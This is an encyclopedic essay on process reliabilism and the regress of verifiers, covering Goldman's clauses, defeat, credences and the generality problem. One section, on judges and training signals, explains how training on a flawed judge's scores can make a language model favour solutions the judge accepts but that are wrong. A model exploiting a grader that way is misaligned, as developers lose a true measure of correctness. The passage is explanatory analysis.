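# Reliabilism about justified belief and the regress of verifying verifiers

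## The regress of reasons and the regress of verifiers

Reliabilism is a view in epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and belief. It holds that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. In the standard version, process reliabilism, a process is reliable if it tends to yield true beliefs, as eyesight in good light does and wishful thinking does not. The believer need not be able to show that the process is reliable, or even have thought about it. Critics reply that this is too easy, because trust in a process needs support. That support has to come from another process, which needs support in turn, and the demand repeats with no obvious place to stop.

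A similar difficulty arises wherever people rely on a checker. Laboratories calibrate instruments against other instruments, AI companies use one model to grade another, and mathematicians now check some proofs with human-written computer programs. A *verifier* here is anything that checks a claim or an output, and we can always ask what checks the verifier.

### Truth, justification and knowledge

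In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks what one must add to true belief to get knowledge. Todd Long, in the textbook chapter *Epistemic Justification*, ranks this as the most important question in the history of epistemology. Beliefs that are true by luck show that something must be added. In *The Regress Problem*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) imagine a man whose phobia makes him believe that there is a venomous snake under his bed. The phobia gives him no good reason to think so, but a venomous snake has escaped from the zoo and settled there, so his belief is true by accident. If he had learned of the escape and of where the snake went, he would have had a good reason for the same belief.

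The man lacks justification. A justified belief is one held in a way that meets the epistemic standard, and theories of justification disagree about what that standard is. On most theories, a justified belief may still be false. A traveller who reads a departure time off the station board is justified in believing it even if the board is wrong that day. But nobody can know a falsehood. On the traditional account, knowledge requires both truth and justification, and since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper most philosophers have accepted that it requires something further. Someone who has no justification for believing or disbelieving a claim can suspend judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* gives the example of the claim that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars. Someone who believed this might be right but would still not know it.

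### Internalism and externalism

Two nurses each read 38.5 °C off thermometers that look alike. One thermometer is accurate, but the other has read a degree high since somebody dropped it last week, and neither nurse has any hint of this. Are their beliefs about their patients' temperatures equally justified?

Internalists answer that they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes internalism about justification as the thesis that if two thinkers are internal duplicates, the same things are justified for both. Externalists deny this, so they can allow that the state of the thermometer makes a difference. A theory that mixes internal and external conditions is also externalist, since even one external condition is incompatible with the thesis. Process reliabilism is externalist because the reliability of a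 process normally depends on how the process relates to the world, and the believer may have no access to that relation.

Internalists disagree about what "internal" covers. Mentalists include a person's whole mental life, while accessibilists include only what the person can reach by reflection. Modest accessibilists require access to the grounds of a belief, such as the remembered reading. More demanding ones also require access to whether those grounds are adequate, which comes close to requiring the nurse to know that her thermometer is good evidence before she may rely on it.

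One motive for internalism is the idea that a belief is justified if it violates no duty. The nurse with the damaged thermometer is blameless, so on this view her belief seems as justified as her colleague's. Externalists reply that we ordinarily distinguish excuses from justifications. Someone who hits an innocent man in the sincere belief that the man is attacking may have an excellent excuse, but many would still deny that the blow was justified. The nurse's belief may likewise be excusable but unjustified. The dispute remains unresolved, partly because moral philosophers disagree about whether the blow was justified.

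### Agrippa's trilemma

The regress is much older than reliabilism. Its classic source is *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014). Sextus lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead to suspension of judgement: discrepancy, infinite regress, relativity, hypothesis and circular reasoning. Later writers credit them to Agrippa, a philosopher about whom almost nothing is known. The sceptical argument relies mainly on regress, hypothesis and circularity, used together.

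Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate the regress with the snake example. Suppose the man believes in the snake because a neighbour told him of the escape. He asks how the neighbour knows, and the neighbour shows him a text message from the police. He rings the head of police, who heard it from the director of the zoo, who heard it from the curator of the reptile house. Each answer is a decent reason, but he can ask the same question about each. The series can go on forever, return to something he has already said, or stop at a claim for which he offers no reason. None of these looks like a justification. An endless series never reaches a source of justification, and a circle supports a claim with itself. If the series stops, either there is a reason to stop at that point, in which case the series has not stopped, or there is no reason and the stopping point is arbitrary.

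Sextus drew a practical moral. One should suspend judgement, go on living by appearances and custom, and enjoy the calm that follows. Modern philosophers care more about the argument than the calm, and the entry on skepticism in the Stanford Encyclopedia sets it out in steps that come to this:

1. A justified belief is either basic (justified, but not by its relation to other beliefs) or inferential (justified at least in part by other beliefs).
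2. There are no basic justified beliefs.
3. So every justified belief owes its justification to a chain of beliefs.
4. Every such chain is infinite, or contains a circle, or contains beliefs that are not justified.
5. No infinite chain justifies a belief.
6. No circular chain justifies a belief.
7. No chain that contains unjustified beliefs justifies a belief.
8. So there are no justified beliefs.

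The argument appears valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must also reject a premise. The classical theories differ in which premise they reject.

Foundationalism rejects premise 2. It holds that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, perhaps by experience, and that all other justified beliefs depend on them. Aristotle held an early form of this view, arguing that not everything we know can rest on demonstration because demonstration must start from something.

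Coherentism rejects premise 6 and the idea that justification runs in a line from one belief to the next. It holds that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and comes from the way those beliefs support one another. A long-standing objection is that a good realistic novel is also coherent, so coherence alone cannot justify believing what it says.

Infinitism rejects premise 5 and holds that an unending, non-repeating series of reasons can justify a belief. Hardly anyone took it seriously before Peter Klein began to defend it around 2000.

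Some philosophers also reject premise 7. On one view, which some trace to Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, chains of reasons end in assumptions that we simply have to make and that are neither justified nor unjustified. This view resembles foundationalism, except that its starting points lack justification, which is the difference that matters most to a sceptic.

Premise 2 rests on the principle that only beliefs based on reasons can justify other beliefs, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science identifies as the basis of the regress argument. Reliabilists deny this principle. Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief can be justified by how it arose. If so, the chain may end in a belief for which the believer has no further reason to give.

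### Checking a thermometer

The same regress arises when we check instruments rather than reasons. Someone who doubts a thermometer can compare it with a second one. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. If they agree, they may share a fault. Either way, the second thermometer needs to be checked against a third, the third against a fourth, and so on.

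Michel de Montaigne, the sixteenth-century French essayist, describes both regresses in a few lines of his *Apology for Raymond Sebond*. To judge appearances we need an instrument, to verify the instrument we need a demonstration, and to verify the demonstration we need an instrument, so "here we are round again upon the wheel". He then tries reason instead, and finds that every reason rests on another, back to infinity. Shortly before this, he compares the senses to a builder's rule. If the rule is crooked, everything built by it is crooked too. The comparison adds that a bad standard distorts all the judgments made with it in the same way, besides leaving them unsupported.

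In practice, the chain of thermometers used to check other thermometers comes to an end. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the country's national temperature standards, describes a short one. An instrument company sends its reference thermometer to NIST, which returns it with a report of the results and their uncertainty. The company uses that reference to maintain a working standard, and uses the working standard to calibrate the units it sells. Every link adds some uncertainty. If the reference may be off by up to 0.02 degrees, and the working standard by up to a further 0.05 relative to the reference, the working standard may be off by up to 0.07. NIST's *Mercury Thermometer Alternatives* also mentions checking a thermometer against a fixed point, such as the temperature at which ice melts, instead of against another thermometer.

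Fixed points such as melting ice did not settle how to measure the temperatures between them. NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* reproduce a comparison of thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three agree at 0 and 100 degrees, because their makers set the scales at those points, but they disagree in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, one would already have to know the temperature. Physicists can now appeal to the theory of ideal gases, but Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that, historically, one seems to need a trustworthy thermometer to establish that a gas behaves ideally. Between the fixed points, thermometry therefore still had its own circle as well as its own regress.

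### Where the two regresses part

The regress of reasons starts when someone asks for a reason to accept a claim, then for a reason to accept that reason. The regress of verifiers starts when someone asks for evidence that a checker is reliable, then for evidence that the source of that evidence is reliable. For example, a thermometer reading of 38.5 is a reason to think that a child has a fever, while fifty earlier readings within a tenth of a degree of a reference are evidence that the thermometer is reliable. Reliability is a general tendency that comes in degrees, so the evidence for it is a record of results, which may be long or short, or drawn from the wrong conditions.

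The two regresses meet when a sceptic asks why the thermometer's reading should count as a reason at all. If the only good answer is a justified belief that the thermometer is reliable, the regress of verifiers becomes part of the regress of reasons. An externalist can deny that this is the only good answer. On the externalist's account, a reliable thermometer can justify a belief about the temperature even for someone who has never wondered whether it is reliable, and evidence is needed only when somebody wants to claim that it is. But people who build on a checker's results usually do want to claim that the checker is reliable, so the externalist reply may be correct about justification and still leave most of their practical problem unsolved.

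### Judges and training signals

In machine learning, a checker's verdicts often change the system it checks. A *judge* is a person or model that scores, ranks or accepts a system's outputs. Suppose developers want a language model, a program that generates text, to solve algebra problems. The model writes four solutions to a problem, and a judge gives a 1 to each solution it accepts and a 0 to the others. These scores are the *training signal*. A training procedure uses them to slightly adjust the numbers inside the model that determine what it writes, so that solutions like the accepted ones become more probable and the others less so. The cycle repeats over many thousands of problems. If the judge accepts faulty solutions, this process makes the model more likely to write similar ones.

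Let J(x, y) be the score that the judge gives to solution y of problem x, and let T(x, y) be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise. The developers want a high average of T, but training raises the average of J. T affects training only through J, so where the two differ, training favors the solutions that the judge scores highly. If the judge is a model that learned from human grades, one can also ask whether the human graders are reliable, and the regress of verifiers continues.

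Reliabilism is a theory about beliefs, and a program that prints a 1 probably does not believe anything. The theory applies one step later, when a person believes that a solution is correct because the judge accepted it.

### Three separate questions

One can ask whether a reliable process produced a given verdict, whether anyone is justified in believing that it did, and whether training on such verdicts yields a model that is right. A yes to any one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to another, though people often conflate them.

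The reliability of the process depends on the judge and the solutions it is given. If the judge classifies 95 in 100 of them correctly, it was that reliable before anyone tested it, just as an accurate thermometer is accurate before anyone uses it.

Whether anyone is justified in believing this also depends on the believer. Suppose one developer adopts the judge because a demonstration impressed her, while another first tests it on a thousand solutions whose correctness she has established independently (her *ground truth*, the correct answers used to measure a judge). Both hold the same true belief about the judge, but only the tester has much of a claim to be justified. Now suppose the belief is false, but the tester's problems were all unusually easy and she had no way of noticing. She still has good evidence for the belief, and internalists will tend to call it justified. A process reliabilist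 will ask whether her way of testing judges tends to produce true beliefs about them, which raises the same question of reliability about her test that she had raised about the judge.

Whether training yields a model that is right depends on which mistakes the judge makes and how the model's solutions change. The figure of 95 in 100 describes solutions the model wrote before training. Suppose nearly all the judge's mistakes are accepting long solutions with a confidently stated false step in the middle. Training makes the solutions the judge accepts more common, so these flawed ones may in time be far more than 5 in 100. The same judge is then judging different solutions. Random mistakes would do less harm because they reward no particular kind of wrong answer, and a model trained on them may even end up right more often than its judge. In both cases, the developer needs a verifier to test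 the trained model itself.

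## How process reliabilism assigns justification and stops the regress

Goldman set out process reliabilism in his 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?". He wanted conditions that settle when a belief is justified, not a synonym for "justified". The conditions had to be stated "in non-epistemic terms", which rules out words such as "evidence", "reasonable" and "good reason". His model was act-utilitarianism in ethics, which says that an act is right if and only if it produces at least as much net happiness as any alternative open to the agent. This definition contains no ethical words, so anyone who knows the facts about happiness can apply it without already knowing which acts are right.

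### Justification without epistemic terms

Goldman explains justification using only psychological notions such as belief, perceptual experience and memory, together with causation and truth. He avoids terms like "solid evidence" because they need explaining too. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* points out, saying that a belief is justified if the believer has solid evidence for it explains little, since we then have to ask what makes evidence solid. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) compares Goldman's ambition with the reduction of temperature to average kinetic energy, which showed how one part of the world depends on another.

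Whether a belief is justified seems to depend on what produced it, because someone can have good grounds for a belief without those grounds playing any part in it. Suppose Jones sees a blue jay in her back yard. She could easily infer that there is at least one animal in the yard, but she believes this only because a notorious liar told her so. Her belief is true, and she has excellent grounds for it, but most people would say that she does not hold it in a justified way.

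Goldman then asks which causes are good. Wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalization typically produce unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning typically produce justified ones. The first group often leads to error and the second mostly leads to truth, so Goldman concludes that reliability makes the difference. The pattern does not prove this because, as Beddor notes, the good processes also tend to yield beliefs that the believer's evidence supports. Evidentialists, who explain justification by evidence, can therefore cite the same examples.

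Others had already connected reliability with knowledge. In a note published in 1931, Frank Ramsey proposed that a true belief is knowledge if the believer is certain of it and obtained it by a reliable process. In 1973 David Armstrong compared beliefs to the readings of a good thermometer. On his account, as summarized in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief that does not rest on inference is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth by the laws of nature. Knowledge has to be true, but Goldman was describing justification, so he could allow a reliable process to produce a justified belief that is false.

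### Truth ratio and threshold

The truth ratio of a process is the share of true beliefs among those it produces in a stated range of conditions. If someone's eyesight produces 1,000 beliefs about nearby objects and 950 are true, its truth ratio is 0.95. Goldman does not say how high the ratio must be for a belief to be justified, and he defends this vagueness on the ground that our ordinary concept of justification is vague too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the ratio need not reach 1 but should presumably be well above one half.

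It is harder to say which beliefs go into the count. On a frequency reading, only the beliefs that the process actually produces count. The Internet Encyclopedia tests this with a man, blind from birth, to whom surgery gives perfect sight. He wakes up, sees a lifelike stuffed cat, hears a miaow nearby and concludes that the cat is real. He is terrified of cats, so he has a cardiac arrest and dies. His new eyesight produced only one belief, which was false, so its truth ratio is zero even though nothing was wrong with his eyes.

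A propensity reading also counts the beliefs that the process would produce in other situations, and so gives a more sensible answer about his eyes. Goldman mostly assumed that the two readings would agree, because the observed frequency should roughly hold in the long run and in realistic situations that never occur. That assumption doesn't help when the process has produced only one belief. The propensity reading also requires us to choose which other situations count. In a world where a benevolent demon makes every wish come true, wishful thinking has a high truth ratio, but most of us would still hesitate to call the resulting beliefs justified. We also have to choose how broadly to describe the process, which philosophers call the generality problem.

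### The base clause and the recursive clause

Perception can produce a belief without starting from other beliefs. Inference cannot, and this matters because even perfect reasoning leads to falsehoods if it starts from them. Goldman therefore needs two principles:

- **Base clause.** If a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs produces a belief, that belief is justified.
- **Recursive clause.** If a process that takes beliefs as inputs produces a belief, the process is conditionally reliable, and the input beliefs are justified, then the new belief is justified.

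A process is conditionally reliable if it tends to yield true conclusions when its inputs are true. Joining several beliefs with "and" is an example, since the result is true whenever all the parts are. Beddor imagines a man called Ken who believes several absurd things, including that the moon is made of cheese, and joins them into one belief. Ken's inference is valid, but his conclusion is unjustified because his inputs are. The recursive clause therefore requires justified inputs as well as a conditionally reliable process.

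The recursive clause can use the word "justified" as a condition without breaking Goldman's ban on epistemic terms, because the word can be eliminated. The same is true of "ancestor" in a definition that says your parents are your ancestors, and so are the parents of any of your ancestors. You can find out whether somebody is your ancestor by tracing the line of parents, without using the word "ancestor". Similarly, you can trace any belief back through the inferences that led to it until only processes, causes and truth ratios remain.

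This tracing makes the theory historical. Suppose someone read a fact in a good reference book years ago and now remembers the fact but not the book. She can offer no reason for her belief except that she remembers it. Theories based only on her present state of mind have trouble explaining why she is justified, if she is. Goldman can appeal to the reliability of both her reading and her memory.

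### Where the regress stops

Ana sees smoke above a ridge and infers that the forest behind it is burning. Her belief about the fire falls under the recursive clause, so it is justified only if the inference from smoke to fire is conditionally reliable and her belief about the smoke is also justified. Her eyesight produced the belief about the smoke without using any other belief as an input, so that belief falls under the base clause. To be justified, it requires only that eyesight like hers be reliable in such conditions.

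The regress stops here because the base clause requires only that the process *be* reliable. Neither Ana nor anyone else needs to believe or show that it is. If she had to believe it, that belief would need to be justified too, and the regress would continue. But the condition concerns Ana's eyes and their surroundings, and a fact of that kind needs no justification.

Goldman rejects the sceptic's premise that there are no basic justified beliefs. He also has a reply to the charge that any stopping point without a further reason is arbitrary. Ana's belief about the smoke differs from a wild guess in how it arose, even if she has never thought about the difference. A sceptic may object that we cannot tell whether our eyesight is reliable. Beddor answers that we might be able to tell. If Ana believes that her eyesight is reliable, some process produced that belief too, perhaps her memory of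 the many times when what she saw turned out to be so. If that process is reliable, her second belief is also justified. The same kind of answer applies if the sceptic then asks about that process, though Ana does not need the second belief to have the first.

Each of these answers is conditional. The sceptic argued that justified beliefs are impossible whatever the world is like, and the reliabilist shows how they could exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that showing we actually have them is a much harder task. So the base clause stops the regress of reasons but does little to stop the regress of verifiers.

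### A chain of good inferences

Suppose Ana goes on to infer from the fire that the police will close the valley road, from the closure that the evening bus will not run, and from this that her brother will not arrive tonight. She has now made four inferences. Suppose also that her eyesight is right 95% of the time in these conditions, and that each inference from a true belief leads to another true belief 95% of the time. How likely is her last conclusion to be true?

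Let p(n) be the probability that the conclusion after n inferences is true. Let b be the probability that an inference from a false belief reaches a true one by luck. Then:

p(0) = 0.95

p(n) = 0.95 × p(n − 1) + b × (1 − p(n − 1))

If an inference from a false belief always yields a false conclusion, b is 0 and the formula reduces to p(n) = 0.95^(n+1). After four inferences, the probability is 0.95^5, or about 77%. After thirteen, it is 0.95^14, or about 49%, so the conclusion is more likely to be false than true. The right-hand column below gives the probabilities if one in five inferences from a false belief yields a true conclusion.

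| Number of inferences | b = 0 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 90% | 91% |
| 4 | 77% | 85% |
| 8 | 63% | 82% |
| 13 | 49% | 80% |

Setting b to 0 gives the lowest possible figures, and real chains will often do better. For example, there may be no fire, only a farmer burning branches, but Ana's brother may still stay at home because he has a cold. Her conclusion is then true, but only by luck. Gettier's counterexamples involve this kind of luck. In one, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's conclusion is true. Most philosophers deny that he knows it. The additional successes in the right-hand column are also due to luck. The column for b = 0 gives the probability that every step is true, so it better measures how often the reasoning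 works as it should.

Yet on Goldman's clauses every belief in the chain is justified. The first is justified because Ana's eyesight is reliable. Each later belief is justified because a conditionally reliable inference produced it from a justified belief, provided that 95% is above the threshold. Although the theory began by tying justification to truth, it implies that the conclusion of the thirteenth inference is justified when it is more likely than not to be false. It also implies that an eyesight belief with the same chance of being true would be unjustified.

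The recursive clause requires only that the inputs be justified, however narrowly they passed the threshold, so the risk of error grows with each step without affecting whether the belief counts as justified. A reliabilist could instead apply the threshold to a belief's whole history. With a threshold of 75%, Ana would be justified after four inferences but not after five, when the figure falls to about 74%. But her fifth inference is as good as the others and starts from a justified belief, so this repair means giving up the recursive clause as Goldman stated it.

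Better logic would not remove the problem either. Suppose Ana makes fourteen independent observations, each 95% likely to be true, and joins them with "and". The inference never fails when its inputs are true, but the probability that the conjunction is true is again 0.95^14, or 49%. A new observation does help. If Ana walks down and sees that the road is closed, she is only two inferences away from the conclusion about her brother, and the chance that all the steps are true rises from 77% to 86%.

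The chain still ends in a belief that needs no further support, so none of this reopens the regress. But it shows that a good starting point cannot guarantee a good conclusion many steps later. Goldman allowed that justification comes in degrees, so his readers can also say that Ana's beliefs become less justified as the chain goes on. That seems right, but we can't tell from the two clauses how much less justified they become.

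### Defeat

A reliable process can also produce a belief that the believer should give up. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, describes Consuela, who sees a red vase in good light and believes that it is red. A usually reliable informant then tells her that the vase is white and that a red light is shining on it. He is wrong, but she has no reason to distrust him. She ignores him and keeps her belief. Most people judge that his testimony is a defeater, something that removes the justification her belief would otherwise have. But her belief still comes from good eyesight in good light, so it is still justified under the base clause.

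One might reply that Consuela now relies on a different process, perhaps "vision while ignoring testimony that her vision is misleading", and that this process may be unreliable. Beddor doubts that the reply works in general. Ordinary people would say that Consuela formed her belief by seeing the vase. And if she thinks the informant is a fool, his remark may not affect what causes her belief. The defender would also have to show that ignoring a defeater always makes a reliable process unreliable.

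Goldman instead added a condition. A reliable process makes a belief provisionally justified, and the belief is justified outright only if nothing defeats it. He then had to define defeat without using epistemic terms. He proposed that a belief is defeated if and only if the believer has available another reliable or conditionally reliable process that would have led her not to hold the belief if she had used it in addition to the process she did use. Consuela's belief about the vase is defeated because she could have believed what the informant told her, which is a reliable process and would have led her to drop the belief.

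"Available" needs a limit, because almost any belief might change if the believer did enough research. Goldman means mental processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out its implications. A belief does not lose its justification just because the believer could telephone an expert who disagrees.

Beddor finds cases where the account gives the wrong answer even with this limit. Harry sees a tree and believes that there is a tree in front of him. He is also extremely good at predicting what Peter Unger, who defended scepticism in 1975, would have advised anyone to believe. He admires the Unger of 1975 so much that if he thought about what Unger would say, he would suspend judgement about the tree. But he is not thinking about Unger and has no reason to. The prediction process is reliable and available to him, and using it would have removed his belief, so the belief is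 defeated on Goldman's account, even though Harry is surely justified in holding it.

An obvious repair is to require that the alternative process lead *directly* to giving up the belief. This would exclude Harry's process, which leads first to a belief about Unger. Beddor replies that we can treat predicting Unger's advice and following it as a single process that results in suspending judgement about the tree. He counts this combined process as reliable because it produces no beliefs, and so no false ones. But a process that produces no beliefs has no truth ratio, so a reliabilist who defines reliability by that ratio could refuse to call it reliable.

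A second case is a harder problem for Goldman's condition. Suppose a curator comes in just after the informant has spoken and explains that the informant has confused this exhibit with another one. The curator's testimony defeats the defeater, and the original belief regains at least some of its justification. But believing the informant is still an available and generally reliable process, and using it would still have led to giving up the belief. Goldman's condition counts a belief as defeated whenever such a process is available, so it implies that this belief remains defeated.

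Requiring the alternative process to be one that the believer *should* have used would introduce an epistemic term of the kind Goldman had set out to avoid. The requirement is appealing because Harry had no reason to consult his inner Unger, and after the curator's correction there is no longer much reason to believe the informant. In *Reasons for Reliabilism* (2021), Beddor explains defeat through reasons to believe while trying to keep what is attractive about reliabilism. According to *Reliabilism and Defeat*, others have concluded that defeat is impossible, or less common than philosophers generally assume.

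Consuela needs no reason to trust her eyes before she relies on them, but under the rule about defeat she may not disregard a good reason to distrust them. This difference is the important point for the regress. There is a separate dispute about whether people may rely on a faculty when they have no reason to trust or distrust it, like Norman the clairvoyant in Laurence BonJour's well-known example.

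### Reliability for degrees of belief

People usually have degrees of confidence rather than simply believing or not. A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability and change in a particular way with new evidence. Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* extends reliabilism to credences by replacing truth with accuracy. If it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain is closer to the truth than a credence of 0.2, though it is not exactly true.

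The Brier score is a standard measure of accuracy. In the version Beddor uses, the accuracy of a credence c is 1 − (T − c)², where T is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The reliability score of a credence is its average accuracy over all situations relevantly similar to the believer's own. His example has two such situations, one rainy and one sunny.

| Credence in rain | Accuracy if rainy | Accuracy if sunny | Reliability score |
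|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

If it is in fact raining, the person with credence 0.9 is much more accurate. She is nevertheless less reliable, because her confidence is further from the share of situations in which it rains. In general, if a claim is true in a fraction f of the situations, the reliability score works out as

1 − f(1 − f) − (c − f)²

The score is highest when c equals f. When f is one half, the best credence is 0.5, which scores 0.75. The term f(1 − f) measures how much the claim varies from one situation to another, and no choice of credence can remove that part of the inaccuracy. This is one reason not to use the same threshold for every subject. Beddor suggests setting it at the highest score the person can achieve on the topic.

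Beddor applies the score directly only to starting credences, those a person has before getting any evidence. These raise their own regress, because evidence supports a conclusion only against background assumptions, such as that things are roughly as they appear, and one can ask what justifies those assumptions. Consistency alone does not justify them, since someone who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese, and of everything that follows from it, may obey the laws of probability perfectly. For Beddor, starting credences are justified only if they score well enough across situations like the person's own, and she need not be able to prove that they do. The regress thus stops where it did for Goldman, at a fact about how well the person's opinions fit her world.

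Later credences need a different test. Suppose it is raining in half of the relevant situations, and what a person sees through the window correctly indicates whether it is raining 90% of the time. She starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is raining, sees what looks like rain, and moves to 0.9. This is clearly the right response, but across all the original situations, 0.9 scores only 0.59, while 0.5 scores 0.75. Applying the same test to later credences would therefore penalize her for learning.

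Beddor therefore scores an updating process by the average accuracy of the credences it would produce across the situations. If she looks out the window in every situation, and moves to 0.9 when it appears to be raining and to 0.1 when it does not, her accuracy will be 0.99 nine times in ten and 0.19 otherwise. The average is 0.91, compared with 0.75 if she ignored the window. A process that always gave credence 1 to the truth would score higher, but nobody can use it, because a person who has the same evidence in two situations has to respond the same way in both.

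Among the processes that respect this limit, the best is often the Bayesian rule of conditionalization. Under this rule, after learning e, a person's new credence in p should equal her old credence in "p and e" divided by her old credence in e. Beddor shows that this is the most reliable available process if her starting credences had the highest possible score, what she learns is true, and she also learns that she has learned it. If her starting credences were badly wrong, conditionalizing on them may be very unreliable, although she will expect it to work well.

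This gives Beddor another way to deal with defeat. Before the informant speaks, Consuela presumably has a low credence that the vase is red conditional on such a person telling her it is white. When he tells her this, conditionalization would lower her credence that it is red, but she leaves it high. So either her starting credences or her way of updating fell short of the most reliable available. This argument assumes that her conditional credence was low. If Consuela had always been convinced that informants lie about vases, conditionalization would leave her credence high, and the fault would have to lie in that conviction. Beddor also uses conditionalization to diagnose bootstrapping, where someone appears to establish that a source is reliable using only that source.

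Credences can also reflect the risk that built up in Ana's chain of inferences. Suppose again that a false step always leads to a false conclusion, so that conclusions thirteen inferences from the first observation are true about 49% of the time. Ana's average accuracy is about 0.54 if she remains 95% confident in them, but about 0.75 if she lowers her confidence to 49%, which is the best a single fixed credence can achieve. The most reliable attitude at that point is therefore close to suspending judgement.

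## Which process and which conditions a reliability figure describes

Goldman's clauses do not specify how to describe the process behind a belief, or which conditions count towards the process's truth ratio. Either choice can change the ratio a great deal, even though the belief and its causes stay the same.

### The maple tree

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine that Smith looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that there is one near the house. She has good eyesight and knows the common trees, so her belief is clearly justified. Light from the tree reached her eyes, her brain responded, and she formed the belief. That sequence of events happened only once. Reliability is a tendency, so a reliabilist has to treat the sequence as an instance of some repeatable type of process and ask how reliable that type is.

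The sequence belongs to any number of types. Smith formed a belief by sight, and she classified a tree by the shape of its leaves. She also identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, since window glass is solid. That last type is unreliable because most solid obstructions block the view, but forming a belief about a maple from a maple-like image is very reliable. Whether Smith's belief is justified therefore depends on which type we count, and the generality problem is to say which one that should be.

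Reliabilists can't just pick whichever process type gives the right answer in each case. Conee and Feldman compare this to a theory that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, where we identify the suitable type by looking at the winner. They ask for a general rule that selects types whose reliability roughly matches how justified the resulting beliefs are. The rule must also remain reliabilist. A rule that recognized only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would be evidentialism stated in reliabilist terms.

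Olsson (2011) explains in *The Generality Problem Naturalized* that a rule for choosing process types can make them too narrow or too broad. A type with only one instance has a truth ratio of 1 if that belief is true and 0 if it is false, so reliability becomes the same as truth. A type that is too broad groups good beliefs with bad ones. Smith can tell from a quick look that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has. If "taking a quick look" is the relevant type, her beliefs about both are equally justified.

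### Algorithms and everyday categories

Psychology might supply the rule for choosing the relevant type. William Alston proposed that this type is the function actually at work in the believer's mind, which takes features of experience as inputs and gives beliefs as outputs. Conee and Feldman reply that many such functions are at work at once. Similarly, when someone boils a pot of water at sea level, they are boiling water at sea-level pressure, boiling water, and boiling a liquid. All three descriptions are physically accurate, and none is uniquely correct.

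Choosing the most specific function picks out a unique type but gives the wrong results. Suppose Smith recognizes an elm by the tiny notches on its leaves. Jones counts the same notches, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm because he thinks nine is the magic number for elms. Only elms have leaves like this, so the type that takes exactly these notches as input and produces exactly this belief is perfectly reliable for both of them, although Jones's belief is silly. Similarly, a type that can only produce belief in one particular theorem has a truth ratio of 1, even if the believer guessed.

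James Beebe and Jack Lyons also appeal to psychology, but they focus on the procedure rather than on one input and one output. For Lyons, the type consists of the algorithm the mind runs, which is its detailed procedure for getting from inputs to outputs, and the values of the psychological variables that affect how the algorithm runs. Attention is plausibly one of these variables, and it would distinguish a careful look from a hurried one. The proposal also handles Jones, because his procedure would give absurd results for other trees. But nobody yet knows which algorithm Smith uses, so we can't yet use the proposal to identify her type. The boiling-water objection may also apply here if her routine for recognizing trees is part of a larger routine for recognizing objects.

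Beebe adds a statistical step, in which we take the beliefs that the same procedure produces and divide them by factors that affect their chance of being true, until no further factor makes a difference. If Smith identifies trees correctly 95% of the time in sunshine and 70% of the time at dusk, sunshine and dusk go into separate types. Dutant and Olsson, in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that this either gives no determinate result or makes reliability collapse into truth. The collapse can happen because we could list the exact moments at which Smith makes a mistake in sunshine. Being formed at one of those moments is a factor that affects a belief's chance of being true, and dividing by it leaves one type with only false beliefs and another with only true ones. We can ban factors like this, but then we need a rule about which factors to allow, which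 is much like the rule we set out to find.

Olsson doubts that reliabilists need to state a rule. They are trying to explain what justification is, and he points out that no theory of justification is a practical method for deciding who has it. On his view, the real question is whether people who agree about whether a belief is justified also agree about how reliable its source is. This is an empirical question, and he thinks cognitive psychology gives some grounds for optimism. Eleanor Rosch found that people prefer to name things at a middle level of generality, such as "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". They may describe ways of forming beliefs at a middle level too. Olsson concludes that only further experiments can settle the question.

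Agreement might not be enough, though. People would probably say that Smith used her eyes both when she saw the tree and when she estimated the number of leaves, yet only the first belief is justified. Olsson needs them to describe the second process more narrowly, and for a reason other than already thinking the belief unjustified. Conee and Feldman make a related point against Frederick Schmitt, who relied on our intuitions about which processes are relevant. They reply that we have intuitions about what affects justification, but none about "the relevant type", a technical term that reliabilists invented.

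### Does every theory have the problem?

Juan Comesaña argues that reliabilism's rivals have the same difficulty. An evidentialist has to explain the difference between basing a belief on evidence and merely having the evidence while believing for some other reason. As *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) summarizes his view, any solution to this problem also solves the generality problem. The relevant type would be something like forming this belief on this basis. But if the type includes the particular belief, the difficulty about theorems returns, since a belief in a theorem is true whatever its basis.

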